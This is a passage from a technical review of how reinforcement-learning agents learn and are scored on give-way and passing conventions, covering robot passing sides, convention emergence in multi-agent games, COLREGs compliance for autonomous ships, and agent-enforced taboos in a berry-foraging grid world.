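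| Encounter | No side penalty | Right-handed penalty | Left-handed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| Crossing | 68% | 85% | 15% |
| Overtaking | 37% | 83% | 14% |

Agents trained without the penalty already had a 90% preference for passing on the right, so the 98% preference under the right-handed policy can't be credited to the penalty alone. The left-handed policy shows the penalty's effect more clearly, because there the penalty reversed the preference almost completely. The choice of side hardly matters to the task. Compared with going straight to the goal at full speed, agents lost an average of 0.30 seconds under the left-handed rules and 0.31 under the right-handed ones.

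The policy trained without a side penalty still preferred to pass on the right and to overtake on the right, a mixture of the two human systems. Chen and colleagues found that such preferences depended largely on the initial network and the random training cases. A preference that emerges in one training run is therefore weak evidence that the preferred side has any advantage.

An arbitrary rule can still be hard to change once agents have learned it. To switch sides, an agent has to try a whole path around its neighbour, which can take hundreds of steps, and small random changes rarely produce such a path. Chen and colleagues solved this by sometimes reflecting the recorded paths, so that a pass on the right became a pass on the left. Without the reflections, policies could still choose the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. A low conformity score early in training may mean that the agents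 have not yet tried the rule, even if they would do well under it.

The agents were not meant to conform perfectly. When two agents are well out of line with each other, the shortest path may lead past the wrong side, and the size of the penalty determines how long a detour an agent will take to avoid it. Chen and colleagues report that following the rules increased extra time by about 20%, or roughly 0.05 seconds per journey. With four agents, preferences for the trained side fell to between 67% and 88%. The score and the penalty use the same regions, with a violation counting if it lasts more than half a second, so the score measures how well agents avoid what the designers penalised, not whether people nearby would find the behaviour considerate.

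Later studies have varied which agents lose reward. In *SRL-ORCA*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2023) surrounded each robot with an area that extends farther on its right than on its left. If two robots' areas overlap, each robot loses 2 from its reward, compared with 15 for a collision. The areas' dimensions imply that two robots meeting head-on need about 25 centimetres between their centres to pass on the right without a penalty, but about 36 to pass on the left. In successful runs, the robots followed the rule in 94.6% of head-on meetings and in all overtaking, while a planner without such a rule did so about half the time. An equal penalty can thus teach a passing side, because both robots should do the same thing. To handle which of two robots should wait, Qin and colleagues used a separate safety program rather than learning. It divides the avoiding between the robots according to assigned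 priorities, so a robot with one third of the other's priority makes three quarters of the adjustment.

Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, taught keep-left and keep-right rules to a robot that had already learned to move through crowds. In both cases the robot started from the same fixed policy and lost 0.25 for being on the wrong side of pedestrians, the same penalty as for hitting one. Its paths changed to suit each rule, although the researchers show this with example trajectories and give no conformity rate. With one of the other training methods they tried, the keep-right robot took longer and longer to reach its goal, and the keep-left robot reached it less often late in training. A large penalty for breaking a rule can evidently interfere with the task the rule is meant to help. The simulated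 pedestrians followed a fixed avoidance program throughout, so only the robot had to learn which side to take.

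## Repeated encounters: how a population settles on one rule

In most of the driving experiments described so far, one network controlled every car, so all the cars changed their behaviour together. Drivers that learn separately have to settle on a shared rule without being told which one, because a give-way rule helps a driver only if the drivers it meets follow it too. To study how populations reach agreement, researchers use much simpler agents that repeatedly play a small game with different partners. These simulations run quickly, so researchers can repeat one a thousand times and count how often the population settles on each rule.

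### Learning from strangers

Sen and Airiau call their version of this process social learning. An agent meets a random partner from the population, the two play a game once, and each learns from its own payoff before meeting another agent. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) adds that agents see what their partner did but not what happens in other meetings. They cannot recognise one another, so each has to develop one way of behaving towards everybody.

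The framework covers two rules of the road: which side to drive on, and who yields when two cars reach an intersection from neighbouring roads. At the intersection, a driver learns separate policies for when the other car is on its left and when it is on its right. A give-way rule is therefore a pair of policies, such as going in the first case and waiting in the second.

The published follow-ups tested only the choice of side, which is simpler because both drivers should do the same thing. Both drivers get 4 if they choose the same side and −1 if they do not. If a share x of the population drives on the right, the average reward is 5x − 1 for driving on the right and 4 − 5x for driving on the left. At x = 0.52, these are 1.6 and 1.4. A small majority that arises by chance therefore gives everyone a reason to join it. In a yielding game, if cars on the right happen to go slightly more often,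 cars on the left do better by waiting, which makes going still better for cars on the right.

In the follow-up studies, 225 agents occupied a 15-by-15 grid and met only neighbours within a set distance. When all the agents used the same learning algorithm, the time they needed to settle on one rule varied greatly.

| Algorithm | How an agent chooses its side | Rounds until a convention formed |
|---|---|---|
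| Q-learning | Picks the side with the higher estimated payoff, but tries a random side 10% of the time | about 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Shifts its probability of choosing each side, faster when it is doing badly | about 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Tracks how often partners chose each side and picks the best reply | about 50,000 |

The Q-learning agents here have a learning rate of 0.1, so they move an estimate about a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. An agent that expects 1.5 from driving on the right will expect 1.75 after meeting another right-hand driver and 1.25 after meeting a left-hand driver.

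Agents that met only their four nearest neighbours agreed on a rule faster than agents with larger neighbourhoods. This surprised Mukherjee and colleagues, who had thought that small neighbourhoods might produce patches with conflicting rules, which would be slow to merge. They attribute the result to repetition, since an agent with four neighbours meets each of them often and has fewer habits to adapt to. The advantage disappeared when the population mixed all three algorithms.

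A few stubborn agents, which always drive on the same side, can speed up agreement. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau found in the 2007 follow-up, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, that one agent that always drove on the right made no difference to the speed, but two or more did. In the 2008 experiments, all the learners still settled on one side when two stubborn agents drove on opposite sides, and each side won about equally often. In one run, even an agent right next to the stubborn left-hand driver learned to drive on the right. Its other three neighbours were learners, and they apparently influenced it more.

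### Two cars on a narrow road

Choosing a side involves no conflict of interest, but when a road has room for only one car, each driver would rather go first. Sugawara (2011), in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games*, simulated a ring-shaped road with four narrow parts and 20 cars driving in each direction. When two cars meet at a narrow part, each either proceeds or stays. If both proceed, they block each other and have to back out, and if both stay, neither gets through. Either way they have to try again, so they lose time as well as reward.

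Sugawara gave every car in a society the same set of payoffs, chosen from five. In all five sets, proceeding alone has a payoff of 3 and a blockage has a payoff of −5. The sets differ in the payoff for letting the other car through and in whether a car is penalized when both stay.

| Type of driver | Lets the other through | Both stay | Insisting is better if the other stays on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
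| Normal | −0.5 | 0 | 59% of tries |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0 | 67% |
| Selfish | −0.5 | −0.5 | 55% |
| Generous | 3 | −0.5 | 76% |
| Self-centred | −5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The last column is a calculation from these payoffs, not one of Sugawara's results. It compares a driver that keeps proceeding until it gets through with one that keeps staying until the other has passed. It assumes that the other car stays with the same probability on each try and that later payoffs count in full.

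Over 1,000 trials, the average lap time fell in every society except the self-centred one. Based on the calculation, this is probably because of what drivers learn early in training, when cars choose more or less at random and the other car stays about half the time. Under those conditions, four types of driver do better by holding back, while self-centred drivers do better by insisting and repeatedly block each other when both insist.

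Self-centred drivers could still settle on a rule. If cars going one way never held back, a car coming the other way would lose 5 by letting them through, but 5 each time it tried to go first, so it would do better to yield at once. Reaching that point is difficult because each side can hope that the other will give in.

In the full paper, *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations*, Sugawara (2011) found that selfish agents with a clear order of preferences formed stable and efficient societies, while an indecisive type that was generous about unfavourable results made societies unstable. The generous drivers in the table fit this description. They get 3 whether they go first or second, so they have no preference between the roles and little reason to keep the one they have. A selfish driver also waits if the other side always goes, but it clearly prefers to go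 if the other side always waits.

Unlike Tanner's conformity scores, lap time measures how much the drivers benefit. But it does not show which side yields, or whether the same side always does. The generous society's lap times improved too, so faster laps do not prove that a rule is stable.

### How the cost of waiting affects the rule

In Sugawara's game, the cars' attitude to yielding decided whether a rule formed. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, varied one number, the reward for stopping safely, and recorded which rule a population adopted. Their cars do not learn by reinforcement. A central program watches for collisions at a simulated crossroads, writes the possible rules for each situation that led to one, and distributes the rules evenly among the cars. A car always obeys the rules it has. Rules that earn more then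 spread through the population, in a process modelled on natural selection:

F′ = F + F(f − θ)

Here F is the share of cars that have a rule, f is the rule's fitness (based on its payoffs), θ is the average fitness of the competing rules, and F′ is the rule's share in the next round.

For two cars approaching from neighbouring roads, the program generates four rules: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. A car gets 0 for colliding, 1 for moving forward safely, and s for stopping safely. Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of 11 values of s. They describe a higher s as greater aversion to collisions, but it could equally represent greater patience, because a car that stops gets 1 − s less than one that moves forward safely, while a car that collides always gets 1 less.

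| Reward for stopping, s | Cost of a collision compared with stopping | Rounds to converge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 286 | Cars never give way and avoid no collisions |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 281 falling to 189 | The best rule in at most 73% of two-car situations; up to 80% of collisions avoided |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times | 54 | The best rule in every two-car situation |
| 1 | stopping costs nothing | more again | Cars always give way, stay where they are and avoid every collision |

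Results were best at 0.7 and 0.8, where cars avoided up to 93% of collisions. The remaining collisions came from situations in which a car follows another and has to decide whether to leave a gap. The car in front does not always stop, so in about 10% of these situations the population adopted a rule of driving on. (The paper's table has the figures for stopping and driving on the wrong way round.)

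At s = 1, every car gives way every time, so no cars collide and none get anywhere. Someone who measured only yielding or collisions would rank this population best. The cars all give way because the reward for standing still equals the reward for moving, so they gain nothing by going.

When everyone gives way to the right, a car does better by following the rule than by never or always giving way, for every value of s between 0 and 1. The car is on each side half the time, so it averages (1 + s)/2 by following the rule. Never giving way would average 1/2, because the car would collide whenever the other car was on its right. Always giving way would average s. Following the rule therefore gains the car s/2 over never giving way and (1 − s)/2 over always giving way.

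A priority rule can therefore survive even when collisions are barely worse than stopping. The reward for stopping, s, affects how easily a population reaches such a rule. At the start, when a quarter of the cars follow each rule, cars that never give way receive an average reward of 0.5, cars that always give way receive s, and cars that follow either priority rule receive an average halfway between the two. Cars that never give way do best at first if s is below 0.5, and cars that always give way do best if it is above 0.5. A priority rule becomes the best choice only once it is more common than the opposite priority rule. When s is near either extreme, its advantage over one of its rivals is also tiny, which helps to explain the slow convergence there.

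Morales and colleagues tested stability separately by adding cars with random alternative rules to a population that had already settled. The original rules won in all 100 simulations. This test may have been too easy to pass, because the fitness formula, as printed, multiplies a rule's payoffs by its share of the population. Under this formula, a rule that 1% of cars have could score at most 0.02, against about 1.7 for an established priority rule at s = 0.7, even if the rarer rule served those cars better. The direct comparison of payoffs is better evidence that the priority rules are stable.

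At s = 0.7, populations adopted "give way to the right" 49% of the time and "give way to the left" 51% of the time, as one would expect if the choice were arbitrary. These figures combine 12 slightly different situations. For example, the program treats a crossing with a third car nearby as a different situation from one without it, and a population chooses a rule for each. If a population chose all 12 rules independently, it would end up with the same rule in every situation in only about one simulation in 2,000. Real drivers would find a mix of rules hard to learn, even though each rule works in its own situation.

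### Which road waits

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, showed the same arbitrariness with reinforcement learning and no central program. Their cars cross a simulated intersection from four directions. A car about to enter sees the three cells to its left, ahead and to its right, and either goes or stops. If two cars in conflict both go, they collide and each gets −6. A car that goes while the other stops gets 5. A car that stops loses d^1.1, capped at 6, where d is the number of steps it has waited. The loss is 1 after one step, about 3.3 after three and 6 from the sixth on.

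The cars learn by trial and error, making fewer random choices the more often they have met a situation. No car stays at the intersection for long, so each passes on its experience to newcomers travelling in the same direction. Otherwise, every car would have to learn from scratch, and a rule would be unlikely to last.

With equal traffic on both roads, chance decided which rule the cars learned. In 508 of 1,000 runs, the north–south cars learned to go and the east–west cars to stop. In the other 492, they learned the reverse. A thousand tosses of a fair coin typically miss an even split by about 16, so the result shows no sign that the simulation favours either road.

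When the north–south road carried 30% more traffic, the choice of rule was no longer arbitrary. The east–west cars learned to stop, which kept the average delay lower than the opposite rule would have. Once the rule had settled, Mashayekhi and colleagues moved the heavier traffic to the other road. The cars reversed the rule within about 6,000 steps, compared with 25,000 to learn it.

The growing penalty for waiting is a likely reason for both results. On a busy road, more cars queue behind one that stops, so waits are longer and the penalty for stopping is larger. After six steps, a car loses as much by waiting as by colliding, so it has nothing more to lose by trying to go. This can push the busier road towards going first even if the cars have no information about the total delay at the intersection.

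The result is a convention in the terms used here, because nobody punishes a car for going out of turn, though Mashayekhi and colleagues call it a norm. With unequal traffic, cars were delayed by an average of 0.98 steps under this convention, compared with 5.53 under simulated traffic lights that responded to waiting cars.

A convention like this can leave a few drivers on the lighter road waiting much longer than everyone else. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore added a term they call guilt, which they switched on only after the rule had settled. A car i that has priority over a car j receives

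−0.5 × max(cost of j − cost of i − 4, 0),

where each cost is the total that the car has paid so far. If the waiting car has paid 10 and the car with priority has paid 2, the result is −2. The program subtracts 2 from the value that the second car assigns to going, and repeats this at each such encounter. If going was worth 5 and stopping −1, the car would start giving up its turn after four of them.

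This term works in the opposite direction from a sanction, since it discourages cars from using the priority that the rule gives them. It reduced long delays modestly. The number of cars with the longest delay, six steps, fell from 650 to 425, and the average delay among cars delayed by four steps or more fell from 4.64 to 4.52. If conformity had been measured by how often north–south cars went first, this improvement would have counted as a fall in conformity.

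### Deciding when a population has agreed

These studies describe whole populations, so they need measures that a study of one shared policy does not, such as the share of agents whose policy follows the most common rule. This share is higher than the share of meetings that follow the rule, because a meeting follows it only when both agents do. Suppose 90% of drivers give priority to traffic from the right and 10% to traffic from the left, and they meet at random. Then 81% of meetings follow the majority rule, 1% follow the minority rule, and in the other 18% both drivers go or both wait.

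Researchers usually declare that a convention has emerged when some measure crosses a threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues used an average payoff of 3.5 in their game of choosing sides. Agents received 4 when they matched and −1 when they didn't, so an average of 3.5 means that partners matched in 90% of meetings. If all agents choose the more common side with the same probability, that probability must be about 95%. For the Q-learners, this threshold is close to perfect agreement, because they still chose at random 10% of the time. Even if they all preferred the same side, their average payoff would be at most 3.525, assuming that a random choice is equally likely to be either side.

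A population can meet the same threshold while split between two rules if its agents have stopped experimenting and meet only their four nearest neighbours. For example, the 15-by-15 grid could be divided into two blocks of columns, with everyone in one block driving on the left and everyone in the other driving on the right. If the edges of the grid wrap around, as they did in the 2007 follow-up, only 30 of the 450 pairs of neighbours disagree. The average payoff is then 3.67, which meets the threshold for a single convention. Mukherjee and colleagues could rule out such a split in the runs for which they mapped every agent's policy, which is a good reason to publish these maps.

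Other studies call a population converged when it stops changing. Morales and colleagues required the share of cars with each rule to stay the same for 30 rounds, and Mashayekhi and colleagues required the value that cars assigned to each action to settle to within 0.001. A population can stop changing without agreeing on one rule. Morales and colleagues describe a stable mixture of cars that never give way and cars that always do, which can arise if no car has a priority rule to spread. They therefore also required every car to have the same rule before they called the population stable.

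Time to convergence is the number of rounds before the population meets the chosen criterion. *Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas* (2015) uses it instead of total payoff, on the grounds that all agents earn the same once a convention exists, so reaching one sooner must bring a higher total. This ignores what agents earn before they converge. In that study's game, drivers get 1 for choosing the same side and −1 for choosing different sides. If one population averages 0 until it agrees in round 100, and another averages 0.5 until it agrees in round 120, then by round 120 drivers have earned an average of 20 in the faster population and 60 in the slower one. The argument also holds only if every possible rule is equally good. In the simulations by Mashayekhi and colleagues, a population could converge quickly on a worse rule, such as making the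 busier road wait.

Finally, everyone within a community can follow the same rule while other communities follow different ones. If two towns have 100 drivers each, and one uses priority to the right and the other priority to the left, conformity to either rule is 50% across the whole population but 100% within the town that uses it. Describing this situation requires both the average conformity within communities and the diversity of rules across them, which could be the number of rules in use.

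The effect of this diversity depends on how often the communities meet. If one meeting in ten is between drivers from different towns, the average payoff in the crossing game with a crash cost of 7 falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Yet no driver gains by switching to the other town's rule, because most of the drivers it meets are still from its own town. A driver with priority does better by waiting only when more than one meeting in five is with an outsider. This is consistent with Sen and Airiau's original experiments, in which two groups that seldom interacted could settle on different rules.

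## Ships: a written give-way rule tested by type of encounter

Ships from every country share the same water, so they follow one written code, the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). An agent learning to steer a ship therefore has to follow this code rather than discover a convention, and researchers can test it separately on each type of encounter the code defines.

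### Three encounters and two roles

The code distinguishes three ways in which two power-driven vessels can be on a collision course. A give-way vessel has to keep clear, and a stand-on vessel has to hold its course and speed. (Starboard is a ship's right side and port is its left.)

| Encounter | Give-way vessel | Stand-on vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both; each turns to starboard, so they pass port side to port side | Neither |
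| Crossing | The one that has the other on its starboard side; it should avoid crossing ahead | The other one |
| Overtaking | The one coming up from behind | The one ahead |

When ships cross, priority to the right applies again, but when they meet head-on, both must make the same manoeuvre, like robots that each keep to their own right.

The give-way vessel has to act early and make a change large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* that this is often not the most fuel-efficient way to avoid a collision. But it lets the other crew see what the ship is doing.

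The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes clear that the other ship is not giving way. Turning aside before then breaches the code, even if done out of caution, whereas an overcautious car at a junction just wastes time. The stand-on vessel must act once the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

### Turning the duty into a formula

Words such as "early" and "substantial" are hard to score. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, therefore wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, adapted their formula. With the later study's times filled in, it reads:

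G( persistent encounter ⟹ F[60 s, 135 s](course changed by 20°) ∧ F[60 s, 210 s](no collision course) )

G means "at all times", F means "at some moment in this interval", the arrow means "if, then" and ∧ means "and". An encounter is persistent if it lasts 60 seconds. Two ships are on a collision course if holding their course and speed would bring them within 1,800 metres of each other and they are closing fast enough to meet within 420 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff use slightly different times and let a turn count from the start of the encounter.

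Suppose a learning ship is heading north at 7.5 metres per second. Another ship, heading west at the same speed, approaches from starboard, and both would reach the crossing point at the same time. The learning ship has to give way. The table applies the study's limits to this case.

| Time | What happens or has to happen |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Each ship is 3,150 metres from the crossing point, and the encounter begins |
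| 60 s | The encounter has persisted, so the duty to give way applies |
| About 82 s | Last chance to start turning, since a 20° turn takes about 53 seconds |
| 135 s | Deadline for having turned 20° to starboard |
| 210 s | Deadline for leaving the collision course |
| About 250 s | The ships would now be 1,800 metres apart if neither had changed course |

A 20° turn satisfies the first condition, which tests whether the other crew could see the ship giving way, but not the second, which tests whether the manoeuvre removes the danger. Even if the ship could make the turn instantly at 60 seconds, the two ships would pass about 660 metres apart. To stay 1,800 metres away without changing speed, the ship would have to turn by about 56°.

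The formula also allows the ship time to act. In the car park, every step of delay lowered a car's conformity, but a ship can comply fully whether it turns at 60 seconds or at 80.

Krasowski and Althoff add a rule that the stand-on vessel must not turn while it has that role. Their program also calculates every position the other ship could physically reach over the next three minutes. If any of these overlaps with the stand-on vessel's projected path, an emergency rule overrides the first and the vessel must make a last-minute manoeuvre. The emergency rule replaces the code's vague permission to act with a definite moment for acting, though a different forecast length would change that moment.

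### Scores for each encounter

Larsen and colleagues trained one ship among scripted ships that moved in straight lines. Their reward penalised collision risk, with extra weight on ships to starboard, instead of penalising rule breaches directly. Wang and Zhao trained two ships together in *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Neither ship could see the other, so each sent a message of three numbers at every step. Both learned from the sum of their rewards.

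| Study | What counted as success | Head-on | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | Correct manoeuvre | 100% | 100% from either side | No isolated test |
| Wang and Zhao | Arriving without a collision | 79.8% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

The two rows measure different things, so they do not show that learning together makes ships worse at following the code.

Larsen and colleagues ran 100 episodes of each test, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The episodes were also very similar, because the other ship's angles varied by only 5° either way. An earlier agent, trained by some of the same researchers, behaved differently depending on the angle of approach. It usually passed behind a crossing ship, but it crossed ahead, with a good margin, when the other ship approached from more than 45°. Larsen and colleagues added a penalty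 to discourage crossing ahead, but a test within 5° of one angle could easily miss a change of behaviour at another.

The test with a ship crossing from port is harder to interpret. Under the code, that ship should give way, but it follows a fixed line. The study implements the rules for head-on and crossing encounters and for give-way vessels, but not the stand-on rule. The agent's 100% score is therefore not evidence that it would hold its course when it should.

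The ships that learned together also did not stand on. In most encounters, both changed course. Wang and Zhao consider this compliant because the code requires a stand-on vessel to act when the other is dangerously close. That exception fits poorly here, since the stand-on ship turned routinely, while the give-way ship was already turning. When Wang and Zhao forced the stand-on ship to go straight, the success rate did not change significantly, but the ships' combined journey was 13% shorter when both turned.

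The summed reward helps to explain this, because two small detours can be shorter in total than one large one, and a detour counts the same whichever ship makes it. The reward also includes a bonus if the give-way ship turns right but nothing for a stand-on ship that holds its course. The pair therefore learned their own efficient convention, which could confuse a human officer who expected one of them to keep going straight.

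If one ship started much closer to the meeting point, both usually went straight at full speed and one crossed ahead of the other. These episodes count as successes when the measure is arrivals without collisions, whichever ship went first.

### Searching for scenarios that break the rule

Random scenarios seldom test a ship's duty to give way, because two ships in open water often miss each other anyway. Müller and colleagues therefore used falsification, a search for difficult encounters, during training. The learning agent controlled one ship and a search program the other.

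For each new scenario, the program picked starting positions and tried up to 320 sets of movements for the other ship. It first looked for movements that would require the learning ship to give way, then for ones that would make it break that duty. The other ship had to obey the code, so that the learning ship was to blame for the violation. The learning ship then trained on these scenarios while the program kept searching for weaknesses in the ship's latest policy.

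Müller and colleagues compared three versions of this search with ordinary training on random scenarios. They trained ten ships with each method and tested them on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the searches. In the table, "search-trained" gives the range across the three versions.

| Measure | Random scenarios: ordinary training | Random scenarios: search-trained | Searched scenarios: ordinary training | Searched scenarios: search-trained |
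|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to give way arose | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance in all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Compliance when a duty arose | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The second row is misleading on its own because an "if, then" formula is true whenever the "if" part is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The ship with ordinary training had no duty to give way in 79% of random scenarios, and each of these counted as compliance. Excluding them lowers the ship's score from 95.7% to 78.3%.

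But excluding them means that the third row compares ships that faced different sets of encounters, because a ship's own movements affect whether an encounter develops. On random scenarios, search-trained ships complied more often when they had a duty, but they also had one more often. They broke the rule in 3.4–3.7% of all random scenarios, compared with 4.3% after ordinary training, a small difference given the variation between training runs. The improvement is much clearer on the searched scenarios, where they broke the rule in about 13% of scenarios, compared with 42% after ordinary training.

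In this second comparison, the ships with ordinary training did worse, even though the search program had designed the scenarios to defeat search-trained ships at various stages of their training. But the search-trained ships had the advantage of practice on this kind of scenario.

Their compliance also had drawbacks. On random scenarios, they reached their destination only 44–47% of the time, compared with 75% after ordinary training. Müller and colleagues saw them make larger evasive manoeuvres, particularly in crossing and overtaking encounters. When ships broke the rule, they often attempted no manoeuvre and kept heading for the destination.

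Both kinds of training used the same reward, including the penalty for breaking the formula, so the higher compliance came from the choice of training scenarios rather than a larger penalty. This gives some support to Tanner's suggestion that cars learned to give way better when the rule applied more often, although the searched scenarios were harder as well as more relevant.

### Removing the forbidden actions

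Krasowski and Althoff took a more direct approach, using a program that checks which actions comply with the formulas and lets the learning ship choose only among those. The other ship follows a scripted, nearly straight course. The table shows results from 600 constructed encounters, averaged over ten trained ships of each kind.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided | Breaches per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
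| No reward term for the code | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Extra penalty for risky positions | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Only compliant actions allowed | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The breach count mixes two units. A stand-on vessel adds one breach for every ten-second step in which it fails to hold its course, while a give-way vessel adds one for each encounter in which it makes no proper manoeuvre. A stand-on ship that drifts off course for a minute can therefore add six breaches, while a give-way ship that sails straight at the other vessel adds one. A separate count for each role would show which duty was harder for the ships.

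The zero breaches come from the filter, so they don't show that the network learned the code. When Krasowski and Althoff switched the filter on for ships that had trained without it, those ships reached their goals in only 44–48% of episodes. They probably ended up in situations they had rarely met in training. In 49 easier encounters based on recorded traffic, the same change lowered the rate of reaching goals by less than five percentage points.

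### One ship with two duties

All these tests of compliance involve two ships, because the COLREGs define encounters only for pairs. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how duties can conflict when there are three. If a faster ship is overtaking yours, you have to hold your course and speed, but if another ship is crossing from starboard at the same time, you also have to turn. Avoiding a collision takes precedence over both duties, but the COLREGs do not specify which to break. Designers of autonomous ships face the same question, because the international safety code adopted for such ships in 2026 calls for compliance with the COLREGs.

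A policy could handle each encounter perfectly on its own and still have learned nothing about what to do when one vessel is overtaking its ship and another is crossing its path. Turning by 20° breaks the ship's duty to the overtaking vessel, and holding course breaks its duty to the crossing one, so even the best possible policy gets 50% when each pair of vessels is scored separately.

Ranking the duty to give way above the duty to stand on would resolve this case. Krasowski and Althoff already use this ranking within a single pair of ships, where the other ship's change of course can reverse the roles. But two give-way duties can also conflict, and their rulebook gives both equal priority. For example, a ship may need to turn to starboard for a crossing vessel while overtaking a slower vessel that lies to starboard.

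Limits on what the agent observes can also cause problems. Larsen and colleagues' agent divides the ship's surroundings into sectors and receives the velocity of only the nearest vessel in each, so it cannot detect a second vessel in the same sector. Its reward adds up the collision risks from all nearby ships, so when duties conflict, it learns to choose the course with the lowest total risk, whichever duty that breaks. Larsen and colleagues warn that correct behaviour in isolated encounters may not carry over to more complex ones.

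Newer work tests learned policies in much heavier traffic but does not score their compliance. For *JaxNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from the recorded movements of more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait. Learned policies could reach most destinations but collided in 20–45% of episodes. Adding a safety program that predicts nearby ships' movements and adjusts each action reduced this to 1–3%. Conflicting duties may explain some of the collisions, but so may the crowded anchorages and the recorded ships, which never react to the learning ship.

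Lercher and colleagues propose a way to judge ships that cannot satisfy every rule. Their ships plan their movements using game theory instead of learning them. Regulators rank the legal duties as far as they can and may leave some unranked. In seven encounters with up to four vessels, the researchers found that every breach in the final plans was either impossible to avoid with the available manoeuvres or forced by another duty that did not rank lower. Checking breaches this way would also make tests of learning ships in heavy traffic fairer, because the conformity score could count only the breaches that the ships could have avoided.

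## When the agents do the punishing

The main experiments in which learning agents punish one another concern foraging and shared resources, not traffic. They are relevant to give-way rules because the penalties come from other learners. In Tanner's car park, the environment detected every breach and deducted the reward automatically. On a real road, much of the disapproval comes from other drivers, who have to notice that somebody pushed in, know that this was wrong and make the effort to honk.

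When agents have to enforce a rule themselves, they have little reason to obey it until others punish violations. Once everyone obeys, there are few violations to practice punishing.

### A taboo on poisonous berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight agents in a grid world full of berries. Each agent has its own neural network and learns from its own reward. There are 24 types of berry, each a different colour, and eating one earns 4 points. Berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. One type is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry earns that agent only 1 point.

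The poison is well worth avoiding. If an agent eats a berry every five steps, being poisoned early in an episode loses it about 22 points after discounting, compared with the 4 it gained from the poisonous berry. But by the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about 20 other berries, any of which might have been the cause. The agents also learn from stretches of 100 steps, which are too short to include both the poisonous berry and its effect.

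A taboo can replace this delayed loss with a quicker one. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour, a mark that only the other agents can see. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour, and hitting a marked one earns the shooter a reward and removes the mark.

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

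At these rates, firing increases an agent's expected reward only if the chance that the target is marked exceeds 57%. Agents therefore have to learn to recognize the mark and to aim before punishing benefits them.

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions, with 15 separate populations in each of the two that had taboos. They call the taboo on a harmless berry a "silly rule", because breaking it does no damage apart from the punishment.

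| | No taboo | Poisonous berry taboo | Poisonous berry and one harmless berry taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berry types that mark the eater | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Avoiding the poisonous berry | Never learned | Learned | Learned better |
| Relapses into punishing unmarked agents | None reported | In some populations | None |
| Total reward of the group | Lowest | Higher | Highest in the middle of training |

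Agents learned the skills in a fixed order. They first stopped punishing unmarked neighbours. They then got better at hitting marked ones, and these punishments rose steeply. After that, the agents ate fewer taboo berries, and punishments fell too.

Compliance came last because agents gain by breaking the taboo while the group is still bad at punishing. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points and risks a loss of 35, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance of punishment stays below about 11%. The limit is lower if another berry is close by.

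This sequence makes some obvious measures hard to interpret. A low number of punishments can mean that nobody enforces the rule or that nobody breaks it. Köster and colleagues point out a similar problem with the time agents spend marked. It falls if agents break fewer taboos, but also if others punish them sooner. The number of taboo berries eaten is a better measure of conformity, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the punishers react.

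### Why a pointless rule helped

Agents ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total with two taboos than with one, even though they had twice as many types to avoid. Köster and colleagues explain that chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas complying means learning to recognise each forbidden berry separately. An agent that eats at random breaks a taboo once in every 24 berries with one taboo, and once in every 12 with two. The second taboo therefore gives the group twice as many early chances to practise punishing, and as punishing improves, agents learn more easily that the poisonous berry is forbidden.

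A longer account of the experiment, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), tests this explanation in two more ways. Populations that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with one taboo and −0.50 with two, although the second narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also took single agents out of training and put each in a room with only one berry or one marked agent. Agents from the two-taboo populations were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

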